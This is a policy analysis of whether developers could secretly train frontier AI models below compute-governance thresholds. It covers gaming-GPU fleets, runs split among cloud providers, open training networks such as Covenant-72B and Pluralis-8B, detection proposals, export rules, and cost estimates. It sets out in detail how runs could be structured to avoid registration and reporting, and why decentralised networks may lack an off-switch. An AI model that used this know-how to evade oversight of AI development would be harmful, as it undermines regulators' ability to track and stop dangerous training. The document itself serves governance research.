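A site in Rahman's simulation needs about 14 bytes of memory for every parameter of the model, because training has to store working values alongside the parameters. A 24 GB card can therefore train a model of at most 1.7 billion parameters on its own, and an 8 GB card one of less than 600 million. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. To reach 10²⁵ operations with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a developer would need almost a quadrillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. The run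 would cross a legal threshold but produce a much weaker model than the threshold implies.

The alternative is to divide one copy of the model among many cards. Rahman's 160-billion-parameter model would need about 96 cards with 24 GB each. The cards would have to pass intermediate results to one another continuously, instead of exchanging an update every half-hour. For a model whose layers are about 12,000 numbers wide, each card would have to send nearly a gigabit a second, but average upload speeds are 57 megabits a second in the United States and 47 in China.

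Compression can help here too. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis, a company working on decentralised training, shrank these intermediate results up to 100-fold, which would cut the traffic to about 10 megabits a second. But compression errors add up, and under Rahman's conservative assumptions, a model divided into only eight parts loses 44% of its compute to them.

Home computers are also unreliable. Even if each of the 96 cards were available 99% of the time, all of them would be available together only 38% of the time. Software can reroute work around a missing card, but this slows training somewhat. Few home cards are available anywhere near 99% of the time, since people play games on them and switch them off at night. If each card were available for eight hours a day, the number needed would rise from 38,400 to about 115,000.

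Running a 4090 at its rated 450 watts all year also costs about €1,000 in electricity, at the average price of 26 euro cents per kilowatt-hour used in *AI-Programmable Wireless Connectivity* (2026). Based on rated speeds, the card uses nearly eight times as much electricity per operation as an H100, or four times if the higher speed is right.

### Folding@home

The largest volunteer precedent is Folding@home, which simulates protein movement to help drug research. Membership surged during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and at its peak the project had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics cards supplied about 94% of the computing speed. The peak speed was 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which Epoch AI calculates would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

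That conversion overstates the computing power available for training, because it assumes training would use the cards as efficiently as protein simulation did. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the raw number to AI. If training reached 30% of that speed, and splitting the work across the cards lost two thirds of the remainder, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

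Protein simulation can be divided into separate pieces, which each volunteer's computer works on alone before sending back the result. If the owner switches the machine off, the project can give the piece to someone else, and no other volunteer has to wait. Training, by contrast, improves one model in sequence, and each step starts from the combined result of the earlier ones. Even with low-communication methods, a computer that misses several exchanges works on an outdated model. Protein simulation also needs less memory, so Folding@home could use cards that would be nearly useless for training a large model.

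### Volunteers, paid contributors and bulk buyers

Folding@home shows that a good cause can attract more than the 115,000 cards in the example above, although most of its cards were far slower than a 4090. But a project that openly recruits that many volunteers can't be secret.

Payment might attract more hardware. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out that volunteer computing peaked at about a hundredth of what one company buys in a year, while Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as 350,000 H100s. Jaghouar and colleagues likewise argue that, with the right incentives, pooled computers could exceed any single training facility. The Bitcoin figure is limited evidence that payment would attract hardware for training, because it measures electricity and most of those machines can only mine. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency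 that people mined largely with graphics cards until 2022, would be a better comparison.

Paid AI networks started very small. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) reports that Akash, a marketplace for computing power, offered 85 A100s in 2024. The largest network Epoch AI found in late 2025 was about 300 times smaller than a leading data centre. The big public run on that network used data-centre chips, so the network's growth is weak evidence about gaming cards. Recruiting paid contributors also requires a public offer and a payment system, which both leave records.

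A single organisation that buys cards in bulk doesn't need publicity or contributors, and it is the only one of the three that could run a large operation in secret. It can also run the cards all day and put many of them in one room, which eases the memory problem. A room could hold about 192 RTX 4090s and stay within the strictest proposal's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Together they have 4.6 terabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. However, they lack the fast links of a data-centre server, so they may run at less than 30% of their rated speed.

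Such a fleet would be much easier to notice than Rahman's 34 sites. With the same two years and the 26% efficiency that he finds at 101 sites, a run of 10²⁵ operations compares as follows:

| | Data-centre chips | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or cards | 544 | about 25,000 |
| Sites | 34 | about 130 |
| Load per site, before cooling | about 21 kW | about 86 kW |
| Total load | 0.7 MW | 11 MW |

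The first column assumes that the chips draw as much power as H100s. At the 4090's launch price of $1,599, the cards alone would cost about $40 million, compared with $31 million for all of Rahman's hardware. If the higher speed is right, a developer would need half as many cards at half the cost, but would still have to buy computers to hold them. Gaming cards would save the developer little or no money, and their attraction is that nobody registers them.

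The purchase might also stand out among top-end cards, though it would be too small to notice in the market as a whole. The RTX 5090, the current top model, made up 0.36% of Steam's survey in November 2025 (Lilly, 2025, *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey*). That suggests 540,000 to 680,000 cards at the time, so a purchase of 25,000 would have been about one in 25. Supply is getting tighter. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) says that AI demand for memory is raising card prices and may stop manufacturers from adding more memory to each model.

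There is little evidence of companies buying consumer cards in bulk. TweakTown's *Will the AI boom see companies buy gaming GPUs* describes one purchase of 60 Radeon cards for AI, far short of 25,000. It also mentions reports of Chinese companies turning to consumer cards because of shortages and export restrictions.

### Small company and university fleets

Small companies and universities own fewer chips than gamers do, but much better ones. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, fast links between its chips and, usually, a business internet connection. If small fleets hold between one million and all of the 3.36 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to "other owners", and those chips average about the speed of an H100, the total is 1 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. That is similar to the raw speed of all the world's gaming cards, and a far larger share of it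 could contribute to a large training run.

Satellites are little help in finding these fleets. One of the four sites that the data-centre classifier missed was a small university cluster. But a university or company has an address, a purchasing department and someone who answers official letters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kW, few enough that a group of governments could write to all the operators.

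To assemble the 544 chips for a 10²⁵ run from 34 organisations with 16 chips each, a developer would need all 34 to give up their servers for two years and keep the arrangement secret. University clusters are especially unsuitable, because the students and researchers who share and queue for them would ask why they were always busy. The developer would more plausibly rent the chips under an ordinary contract, without telling the owners what the run was for.

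### Tracking every chip that matters

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that authorities could track new chips at any compute threshold, but this conclusion covers only AI accelerators. They exclude consumer cards and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether someone could use this hardware to break an agreement. Under future work, they acknowledge that better hardware and low-bandwidth training will make it possible to perform a given amount of compute on consumer cards.

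This exclusion matters little at high thresholds. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need hundreds of thousands of 4090s, a large share of all top-end cards. At 10²⁴, the cap in the strictest draft treaty, 3,840 cards could finish the run in a year even if two thirds of their computing power were lost, and they would fit in 20 rooms of 192 cards each. The claim that tracking works at any threshold is therefore wrong for low thresholds, where gaming cards are a practical substitute.

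Extending the registry to gaming cards would be difficult. The cards use ordinary graphics memory and don't need the advanced packaging that AI chips do, so inspectors couldn't cross-check packaging and memory records to verify production. There are also eight or nine times as many gaming cards as AI chips, most of them in people's homes. Requiring sellers to report bulk purchases of high-memory cards would cover far fewer people and target the only buyers who could use the cards for a large secret run.

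## Cloud rental records and runs split among providers

A developer who rents chips needs no building to house them and leaves no record of buying them, but the cloud company that owns the chips meters their use, bills for it and can switch them off.

### What a provider knows about its customers

According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), cloud companies already collect most of what a regulator would need. They know the customer's name, billing address and payment card, and the address, device and time of each login. A customer who wants many chips must say in advance which type, how many and for how long. While the chips run, the provider measures electricity use, traffic between servers, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some providers also record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. Providers don't normally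 look at the customer's code, training data or settings, because doing so would violate the customer's privacy.

Cloud rental records can be used to calculate the most operations a customer could have performed, but they don't directly show whether the customer was training a model. Training usually keeps every chip busy day and night, with heavy traffic between servers and little to the outside. A chatbot service handles requests from users, so demand falls when they sleep. A climate simulation is harder to tell from training because its servers also work constantly and exchange a lot of data. Some cloud companies have published workload records for researchers to classify, but Seferis and Fist say these datasets don't represent frontier training.

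Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, makes the distinction even harder to draw. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips than earlier stages of training. Much of the work is generating attempts, which looks a lot like answering users.

Seferis and Fist propose a method that doesn't require precise classification. It first asks customers to declare what a job is for. If they declare something other than training, the method compares the job's total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers with set thresholds. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and one that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training". For total operations, they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴, a hundredth of the reporting threshold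 in a 2023 US executive order, so that the method still flags the pieces of a split run.

A customer might disguise training as a chatbot service by adding fake internet traffic. Seferis and Fist argue that disguises can only add activity, so the job would still exceed the thresholds. This is convincing for total operations but less so for bandwidth, which low-communication training methods reduce. However, exceeding one threshold is enough to trigger the flag.

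This caution produces many flags because the method counts theoretical operations. At full rated speed, 32 H100s, the number in four ordinary servers, perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. Any company that rents four such servers for a year would therefore count as potentially training, and a million rented chips could supply about 31,000 such customers. Seferis and Fist consider false alarms acceptable because few companies can finance frontier training, but their low threshold also flags thousands of companies that can't.

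### A run of 10²⁶ operations at five or ten providers

A developer can split a training run among cloud providers in two ways. In sequential structuring, the developer trains with one provider, saves the partly trained model and continues with another. In parallel structuring, the developer rents from several providers at once, trains a copy of the model on each and regularly synchronises the copies.

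Suppose that a run of 10²⁶ operations lasts 100 days and the chips reach 30% of their rated speed. Without any loss from splitting, it needs about 39,000 H100s. Equal shares would look like this to each provider:

| Arrangement | Operations per provider | H100s rented | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10²⁶ | 39,000 | 100 days | 94 million |
| Five, sequential | 2 × 10²⁵ | 39,000 | 20 days | 19 million |
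| Five, parallel | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,800 | 100 days | 19 million |
| Ten, sequential | 10²⁵ | 39,000 | 10 days | 9.4 million |
| Ten, parallel | 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 100 days | 9.4 million |

If only jobs of 10²⁶ operations or more had to be reported, none of the five or ten providers would have to report its share. Even the smallest share, a tenth of the run, is a large order. It would cost about $19 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and its chips would draw roughly 5 megawatts before cooling. The provider would know this customer well but would not know that nine competitors were also serving it. A reporting threshold of 10²⁴ operations would catch every share in the table. The developer would have to split the run into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below that threshold.

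Seferis and Fist consider sequential structuring the easiest and cheapest form because the training hardly changes. But it requires each provider to have 39,000 chips free at once, which limits the choice to large companies.

Parallel structuring needs far fewer chips at each provider, and low-communication training makes it practical because the providers' clusters need to exchange only a compressed update every half-hour or so. Each provider's chips keep their fast links to one another, so the developer avoids the memory and efficiency problems of very small sites. Splitting the run still loses some efficiency. If a ten-way split lost about as much as an eight-way split did in the experiments that Epoch AI reviewed, each provider would supply nearly 6,000 H100s instead of 3,900. Kryś and colleagues conclude that the new methods make parallel structuring much more feasible, though they don't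 know how likely anyone is to try it.

### Adding the pieces together

To find split runs, Seferis and Fist propose a second calculation, which starts from one customer's jobs at all providers:

1. Collect the jobs already classified as training or potentially training.
2. Add up the operations of jobs that followed one another.
3. Add up the operations of simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data.
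4. Combine the two kinds of job, in case the developer used both methods.
5. Send the customer for inspection if a total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

Seferis and Fist include the speed test because they aim to slow secret training, not to make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and consider the public "effectively safe" if evasion stretches training to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

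They argue that the method would work but report no test on real or simulated rental records. The argument is strong for sequential structuring, since adding up one customer's consecutive jobs requires little more than accurate billing. However, investigators must also know who the customer is. If ten companies under common control each rent a tenth of the run, they will appear in the calculation as ten unrelated customers.

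The argument that parallel runs can be detected has weakened. Seferis and Fist say that even a 1,000-fold reduction in communication would leave a large and regular exchange of data. But they relied on experiments with four servers and models of up to a billion parameters, and a public run has since trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

They would set the data threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For the 160-billion-parameter model in the earlier traffic example, sending a full update every four seconds for 100 days comes to about 690 million gigabytes. Sending a compressed update every 38 minutes comes to about 8,100 gigabytes, or 85,000 times less. A threshold set 1,000 or 10,000 times below the full-update total would miss the compressed run.

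Providers could lower the threshold, but then they would flag ordinary backups. The compressed updates amount to 81 gigabytes a day, about as much data as a customer would send by copying the model's parameters to outside storage every four days. Seferis and Fist say a training run should normally exchange no data with the outside world, which seems too strict for a customer who keeps backups with another company.

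They accept that their method fails if the pieces exchange almost nothing. In a "mixture of experts" model, for instance, different parts of the network handle different inputs. Researchers have trained such parts separately and joined them afterwards, though not at frontier scale. A regulator could then link the pieces only through the customer's identity, payments and staff, not through traffic.

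### Identifying customers and sharing records

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the first prominent proposal for "know your customer" rules for compute providers, which would require cloud companies to verify the identity of their large customers, as banks do. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends also monitoring rentals below the reporting threshold, partly to spot customers who split up their rentals to stay under it.

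For each flagged rental, a reviewer would need the customer's verified owner, the dates, and the number and type of chips. To look for parallel runs, they would also need the volume and destinations of outside network traffic. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers share their data with one another or with a central regulator, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. This works only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same company. Someone also has to know which companies share an owner, so the system must still record names somewhere.

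Customers have good reason to object to providers sharing rental records with each other, because the records can reveal when a company is training a model and roughly how large the model is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers while building models of their own, so direct sharing would give them their rivals' plans. Exchanging customer data among competitors could also break competition law. Sending the records only to a regulator answers both objections, because the regulator can add up the usage without telling providers about one another's customers.

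This approach doesn't fully answer the privacy objection, since a government would still receive a list of companies that use AI chips. With a flag at 10²⁴, the list would be long and mostly irrelevant. A higher flag would shorten it but leave more room for splitting runs into rentals too small to be flagged. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common body and procedure. They suggest that providers could start sharing voluntarily before then, but this would bring back the competition problem.

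Chips might eventually certify facts about a job without revealing its code or data, so customers would have to disclose less. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI hardware would take two to four years.

### The law on renting chips

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

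US policymakers have since turned their attention to Chinese companies that rent chips they can't lawfully buy. As of July 2026, US export controls did not generally stop a data centre in, say, Southeast Asia from renting advanced chips to these companies, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security authority over such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, eeNews Europe reports, but the Senate had not voted by the end of July. The bill is not among the three chip measures that Eastland lists in the defence package.

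The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without it. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

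Several parts of the rule resemble the proposals against structuring. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that missing information is a warning sign that suppliers must resolve before selling. The rule also covers customers who use the chips to train models for a restricted company, so the company can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary.

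The limit applies across "linked data centers" as well as at single ones. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* that these are facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. It is unclear whether data centres owned by competing companies become linked when a customer's jobs exchange an update every half-hour. This matters because ten data centres just under the limit would together provide about 7,500 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 17 months at 30% of rated speed and with no splitting loss.

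The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The Bureau now says the restriction has existed since 2023, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical of that claim.

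The US, EU and Malaysian measures described here would not expose an American developer who splits a run among American providers. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but would not require them to. EU law makes the developer, not the cloud company, responsible for reporting a large model. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would help a regulator find the providers but not identify their customers.

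### Are there few enough providers to watch?

Heim and another compute governance researcher, Konstantin Pilz, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about split training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for a frontier model, even counting several locations together. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases and have the cloud companies among them share customer data. Seferis and Fist likewise assume that fewer than ten providers are capable of frontier training.

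Both figures cover only companies that could supply a whole run. In a parallel run, each provider needs only enough chips for its share, and many more companies have 3,900 H100s than have 39,000. For a run of 10²⁵ operations split ten ways, each share falls to 390 H100s. There is no public count of the cloud companies that could fill such orders. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese customers suggests that a list of a dozen companies would miss a substantial part of the market.

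Resellers also split the records, because the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller, while the reseller knows the customer but has no measurements of power or traffic. Renters can also spread small orders among many hosts through online marketplaces for spare servers. The evidence on the size of these marketplaces is old, but one of them, Akash, had 85 A100s in 2024, far too few for any of these examples.

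Smaller clouds depend on the same chip suppliers as the large ones, which gives those suppliers some control. Nvidia has said it will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. This rule limits how far a provider can specialise in Chinese customers, but a provider with 10,000 chips could still rent 3,900 of them to one such customer.

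When one of the biggest cloud companies, such as Google, trains a model in its own data centres, it has no outside customer to identify, and no independent company keeps the records. A regulator could require the same reports on the company's internal use, but it would then have to audit them itself.

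## Open training networks that anyone can watch

Unlike a company training a model in its own data centres, a network that trains one on strangers' computers can't keep its records to itself, because the strangers need much of the information that a regulator would want. Some of these networks are "permissionless", meaning that anyone who meets the published requirements can join without being on an approved list.

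### What contributors need to know

Before offering a server, a contributor needs to know what model the network is training, what hardware it accepts and where to get the software. Newcomers also need a recent copy of the model, or of the part they will work on, because updates based on an old copy would hold the others back. The network has to check everyone's work, since some contributors may be careless or malicious, and it has to give contributors a reason to stay, such as payment or a place in a public ranking. The organisers have never met most contributors, so whatever reaches contributors can also reach a regulator, and an official with suitable hardware could join the network.

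Open training networks don't have to release the models they train. Pluralis gives each contributor only one portion of its model (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*) and hopes to make it impossible for anyone to extract the whole.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, the run whose participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage, used about 1.1 trillion tokens of training text, as Lidin and colleagues report. At six operations per parameter per token, its total compute was

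6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Besides the chips, each participant needed an identity on Bittensor, a blockchain whose users supply computing power to AI projects. In each round, a validator program tested how well the model predicted a small sample of text before and after adding a participant's update. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. An update that helped more with the other text earned a negative score, because the participant might have copied someone else's work.

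Each round had 20 places, and the organisers set the rewards so that slightly more than 20 participants would compete for them. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs used.

This arrangement left a detailed public record. Lidin and colleagues used the blockchain to count at least 70 contributors, and an outsider could have done the same. Every participant could see where the others stored their updates. Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One* announced the first saved copy of the model, and the developers have since released intermediate and final copies under an open licence. A regulator can download these copies and test what the model can do, which is impossible with a secret run.

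Anyone who knew the training settings could also have calculated the run's pace. In each round, every contributor processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long:

- Tokens per round: 16.9 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 199 million
- Operations per round: 6 × 72 billion × 199 million ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹
- Operations per day, at about 21 minutes a round: 5.9 × 10²¹

At that pace and without interruptions, the run would take about 81 days, and reaching 10²⁴ operations would take about 170. A regulator could therefore see months ahead that an open run was going to cross a threshold, without relying on the developer to report it.

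### INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B

INTELLECT-1 used servers from 30 sponsors in five countries, with up to 112 H100s working at once. Jaghouar and colleagues ran a public dashboard during training and released the model, its intermediate copies, the training data and the software. Lidin and colleagues class the run as "whitelisted" because its organisers approved the contributors. The organisers chose to make the run public even though they didn't need to attract strangers.

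Pluralis-8B ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. It was open to individual graphics cards with at least 24 GB of memory and an internet connection of at least 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues limited the run to 60 outside machines at a time. They received requests from 612 internet addresses, of which 208 joined at least once. They measured the run's total compute as 3.08 × 10²² operations. An outsider using the six-operations rule would have estimated 2.6 × 10²², which is about a sixth too low but close enough to compare with a threshold.

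The project's public dashboard showed the model's progress, the training speed, the number of machines and their geographic distribution, and live readings from each machine. In one copy of Pluralis's dashboard, apparently from around the time the first contributors joined, the company's own machines supplied 92% of the computing speed. The outside share grew later. The run drew hundreds of machines, but the combined rated speed reached only about 39,700 trillion operations a second, equal to 40 H100s, or five ordinary servers.

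### Who the contributors are

An outsider can tell that an open run exists, how big it is and how fast it is going, but may not learn who operates the machines. Covenant-72B's participants appeared on the blockchain as numbered identities that can change owners, so Lidin and colleagues treat their count of 70 as a minimum. The validator checked participants' updates but did not inspect their chips, so the record doesn't prove what hardware anyone used.

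Pluralis had better information about hardware. Avraham and colleagues say the 330 contributing machines mostly had consumer graphics cards and were connected over the internet. Yet the median machine had 504 GB of main memory and downloaded at 703 megabits a second. Few home computers have that much memory, so many of these machines were probably rented servers, in which case a hosting company knows who paid for them.

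A large group of machines also left the run at once, about two thirds of the way through. Avraham and colleagues suggest that one operator may have withdrawn or a computing provider may have failed. In either case, many contributors that seemed separate would have shared an owner or a host. If contributors connect through relays, the dashboard's map may also be wrong, like the maps of Bitcoin mining.

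The organisers know more than the public does. Pluralis keeps a database linking contributors' accounts to their machines, and a regulator with legal authority over the company could demand it.

### Watching a run and stopping it

A regulator may be able to watch a training run but have nobody it can order to stop it. Kryś and colleagues worry that this would be the case with a true peer-to-peer network. Its computers would find one another, check one another's work and replace any that dropped out, so closing one company or seizing a few machines wouldn't end the run. A finished model running on such a network could be just as hard to shut down. Kryś and colleagues consider an ordinary open release less worrying in this respect, because running a powerful model at scale still takes specialised chips, typically in large data centres where governments can intervene. They say developers of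 decentralised AI acknowledge this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

The usual reply is that no network has yet got rid of its centre. Kryś and colleagues, who accept this, distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where one server combines the updates, from operational centralisation, where an organisation assigns work and monitors the machines. All three runs had central parts:

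- INTELLECT-1's organisers approved the contributors, connected their servers through one private network and used a master record to track which servers were running.
- Covenant-72B relied on its validator and on commercial cloud storage. Its developers also changed the training settings partway through, once because fewer participants than expected had joined.
- Pluralis-8B "was not decentralized", as Avraham and colleagues put it. Pluralis ran the first and last portions of the model, the programs that passed work between portions, and the machines that averaged the updates. It also issued each contributor a digital credential that soon expired, so it could remove a contributor by refusing to renew it.

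Because of these differences, Covenant-72B would have been harder for a government to stop than Pluralis-8B, although both were easy to see. Contributors to Pluralis-8B worked on only the middle 20 of the model's 32 layers. Pluralis ran the other layers on its own machines, and all training text had to pass through them, so switching those machines off would have ended training at once. Covenant-72B's participants each held the whole model, so if its organisers had been ordered to stop, the participants could have tried to continue with a new validator.

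Acting against individual contributors would probably only slow an open run. Covenant-72B usually had several more participants than it could use, and Pluralis never gave a place to 404 of the addresses used to apply.

The central parts remain partly because strangers' machines are unreliable. Pluralis let only its own computers average updates, because a contributor who dropped out midway would spoil the averaging for everyone. When outsiders joined, requests to the network's shared directory took nine to ten times as long.

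But these networks are becoming less centralized. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a September 2026 test with a 13-billion-parameter model in which participants passed work directly to one another instead of through central programs. The company's stated goal is a network that needs no central coordination. Governments may not always have an operator they can order to stop a run. Their best opportunity to intervene may come before it starts, while identifiable developers are still building and launching the network.

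### The same software among invited members

The software doesn't need a public audience. Avraham and colleagues say that their admission system can apply strict rules to a large public run or relaxed ones to a small internal experiment, and Pluralis tested it internally on machines from several cloud providers. INTELLECT-1 had already shown that a run can work with approved members only. Both projects have published their code, so a group of organisations could use it without announcing anything. Most of the easy evidence would then disappear:

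| Trace | Open network | Invited members only |
|---|---|---|
| Call for contributors | public | private |
| Progress and rankings | usually public | members only, if kept at all |
| Blockchain identities and rewards | public, where used | unnecessary |
| Copies of the model | often public | members only |
| Chip purchases and cloud rentals | present | present |
| Traffic between sites | present | present |
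| People who know about the run | anyone interested | members and their staff |

The remaining evidence is the kind that regulators already struggle to use against distributed runs. It would be somewhat stronger for a private version of Pluralis's network than for a run using DiLoCo. Each site in Pluralis's network must keep passing results to others, so a contributor needs 113 to 186 megabits a second at the busiest times, by Avraham and colleagues' estimate. Rahman's figure for a small site in a run above 10²⁵ operations is less than 40 megabits a second.

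A private group would also lose the main benefit of an open network, access to strangers' hardware. Its members would have to supply all the chips, and each new member would add people who could reveal the run. But members who trusted one another could do without the scoring and payments. Regulators can't infer how many private networks exist from the number of open ones, because only the open ones are run by people who want attention.

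### How far below the thresholds

None of the three runs came near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how many times larger each run would have to be to reach the strictest draft treaty's cap (10²⁴), the EU threshold, or the revoked US reporting threshold (10²⁶).

| Run | Operations | To reach 10²⁴ | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 32 times | 325 times | 3,250 times |
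| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 17 times | 167 times | 1,670 times |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.1 times | 21 times | 208 times |

Covenant-72B is also much less capable than current leading models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

Covenant-72B may no longer be the largest run of its kind. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* claims that distributed training has reached 100 billion parameters. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, but training a model of that size on as much text as Covenant-72B used would take about 6.6 × 10²³ operations, about a fifteenth of the EU's threshold.

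An open run could reach 10²⁵ operations in early 2028 if compute kept growing as it did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute, and its report appeared 15 months later. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Pluralis-8B, which came later, was smaller than either. If adding participants caused no further loss of efficiency, about 80 contributors with hardware like that of Covenant-72B's contributors could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year of continuous work. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors over the whole run, but never more than 20 in the same round.

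## What it costs to keep every site small

Companies and governments are already interested in splitting training runs among a few big data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, argue that distributed training would let Europe combine clusters that are too small for frontier work on their own. Sites that large would be easy to find. A developer who wants to avoid detection needs much smaller ones, whose limited memory and ordinary internet connections make training more expensive.

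Rahman's simulation appears to be the only detailed estimate of the cost of keeping every site small. He assumes that no site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, each site has a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and training lasts up to 740 days. He then looks for the cheapest hardware that reaches a given amount of compute. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty that would leave sites of this size unregistered. He has released the simulator, so critics can change the assumptions.

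### Two kinds of loss

The calculation starts with nominal compute, the operations that the chips actually perform, and reduces it twice:

compute after distribution losses = nominal compute × η

quality-adjusted compute = compute after distribution losses × χ

The first factor, η (eta), compares the efficiency of the split run with that of a single cluster training the same model. An η of 0.5 means that a single cluster could have achieved the same result with half the operations. Compressing the updates lowers η, as does drift between copies of the model, which increases with more copies and less frequent synchronisation. If several sites share one copy, compressing the intermediate results that pass between them lowers η further.

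The second factor, χ (chi), accounts for a badly proportioned model. Any amount of compute has a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Rahman estimates it with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from those two quantities. A small site can't hold a large model, so a developer with plenty of compute ends up training too small a model on too much text. The extra text still helps, but less than extra parameters would have.

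In the 10²⁵ case, 34 sites hold 544 chips. Each chip is rated at about 1.98 quadrillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed, and Rahman's results imply that it reaches 40% of that:

- Nominal compute over 740 days: 544 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 63.9 million seconds ≈ 2.75 × 10²⁵
- After distribution losses, with η = 0.37: about 10²⁵
- After the adjustment for proportions, with χ = 0.63: 6.4 × 10²⁴

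The developer therefore benefits from less than a quarter of the operations. The second loss comes from the limited memory at each site. By the Chinchilla formula, a well-proportioned model for this much compute would have about 420 billion parameters and train on about 11 trillion tokens. The sites can hold only 160 billion parameters, so they process about 29 trillion tokens, which is seven times as many tokens per parameter as the formula recommends.

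Rahman thinks χ overstates the loss in moderate cases like this. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because smaller models are cheaper to use afterwards. A developer who would have done so anyway loses less than calculated, so a fair value for the run is between 6.4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵.

A legal threshold, however, applies to the number of operations performed, regardless of how little they achieve. The 34 sites would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about nine months, with well over half the training still to do. For the same quality of model, splitting the run makes it a violation sooner, but doesn't make it easier to find.

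### The price of hardware

The cost per operation rises steeply with the size of the run:

| Compute after distribution losses | Sites | Hardware | Cost per 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | $3.1 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | $12 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $38 million |

The size limit barely hinders the smallest run, since two rooms of equipment are enough to exceed the strictest draft treaty's cap. The 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about three times as much as it would in one cluster. Scaling that distributed run up to 10²⁶ FLOP takes ten times the compute but costs more than 120 times as much.

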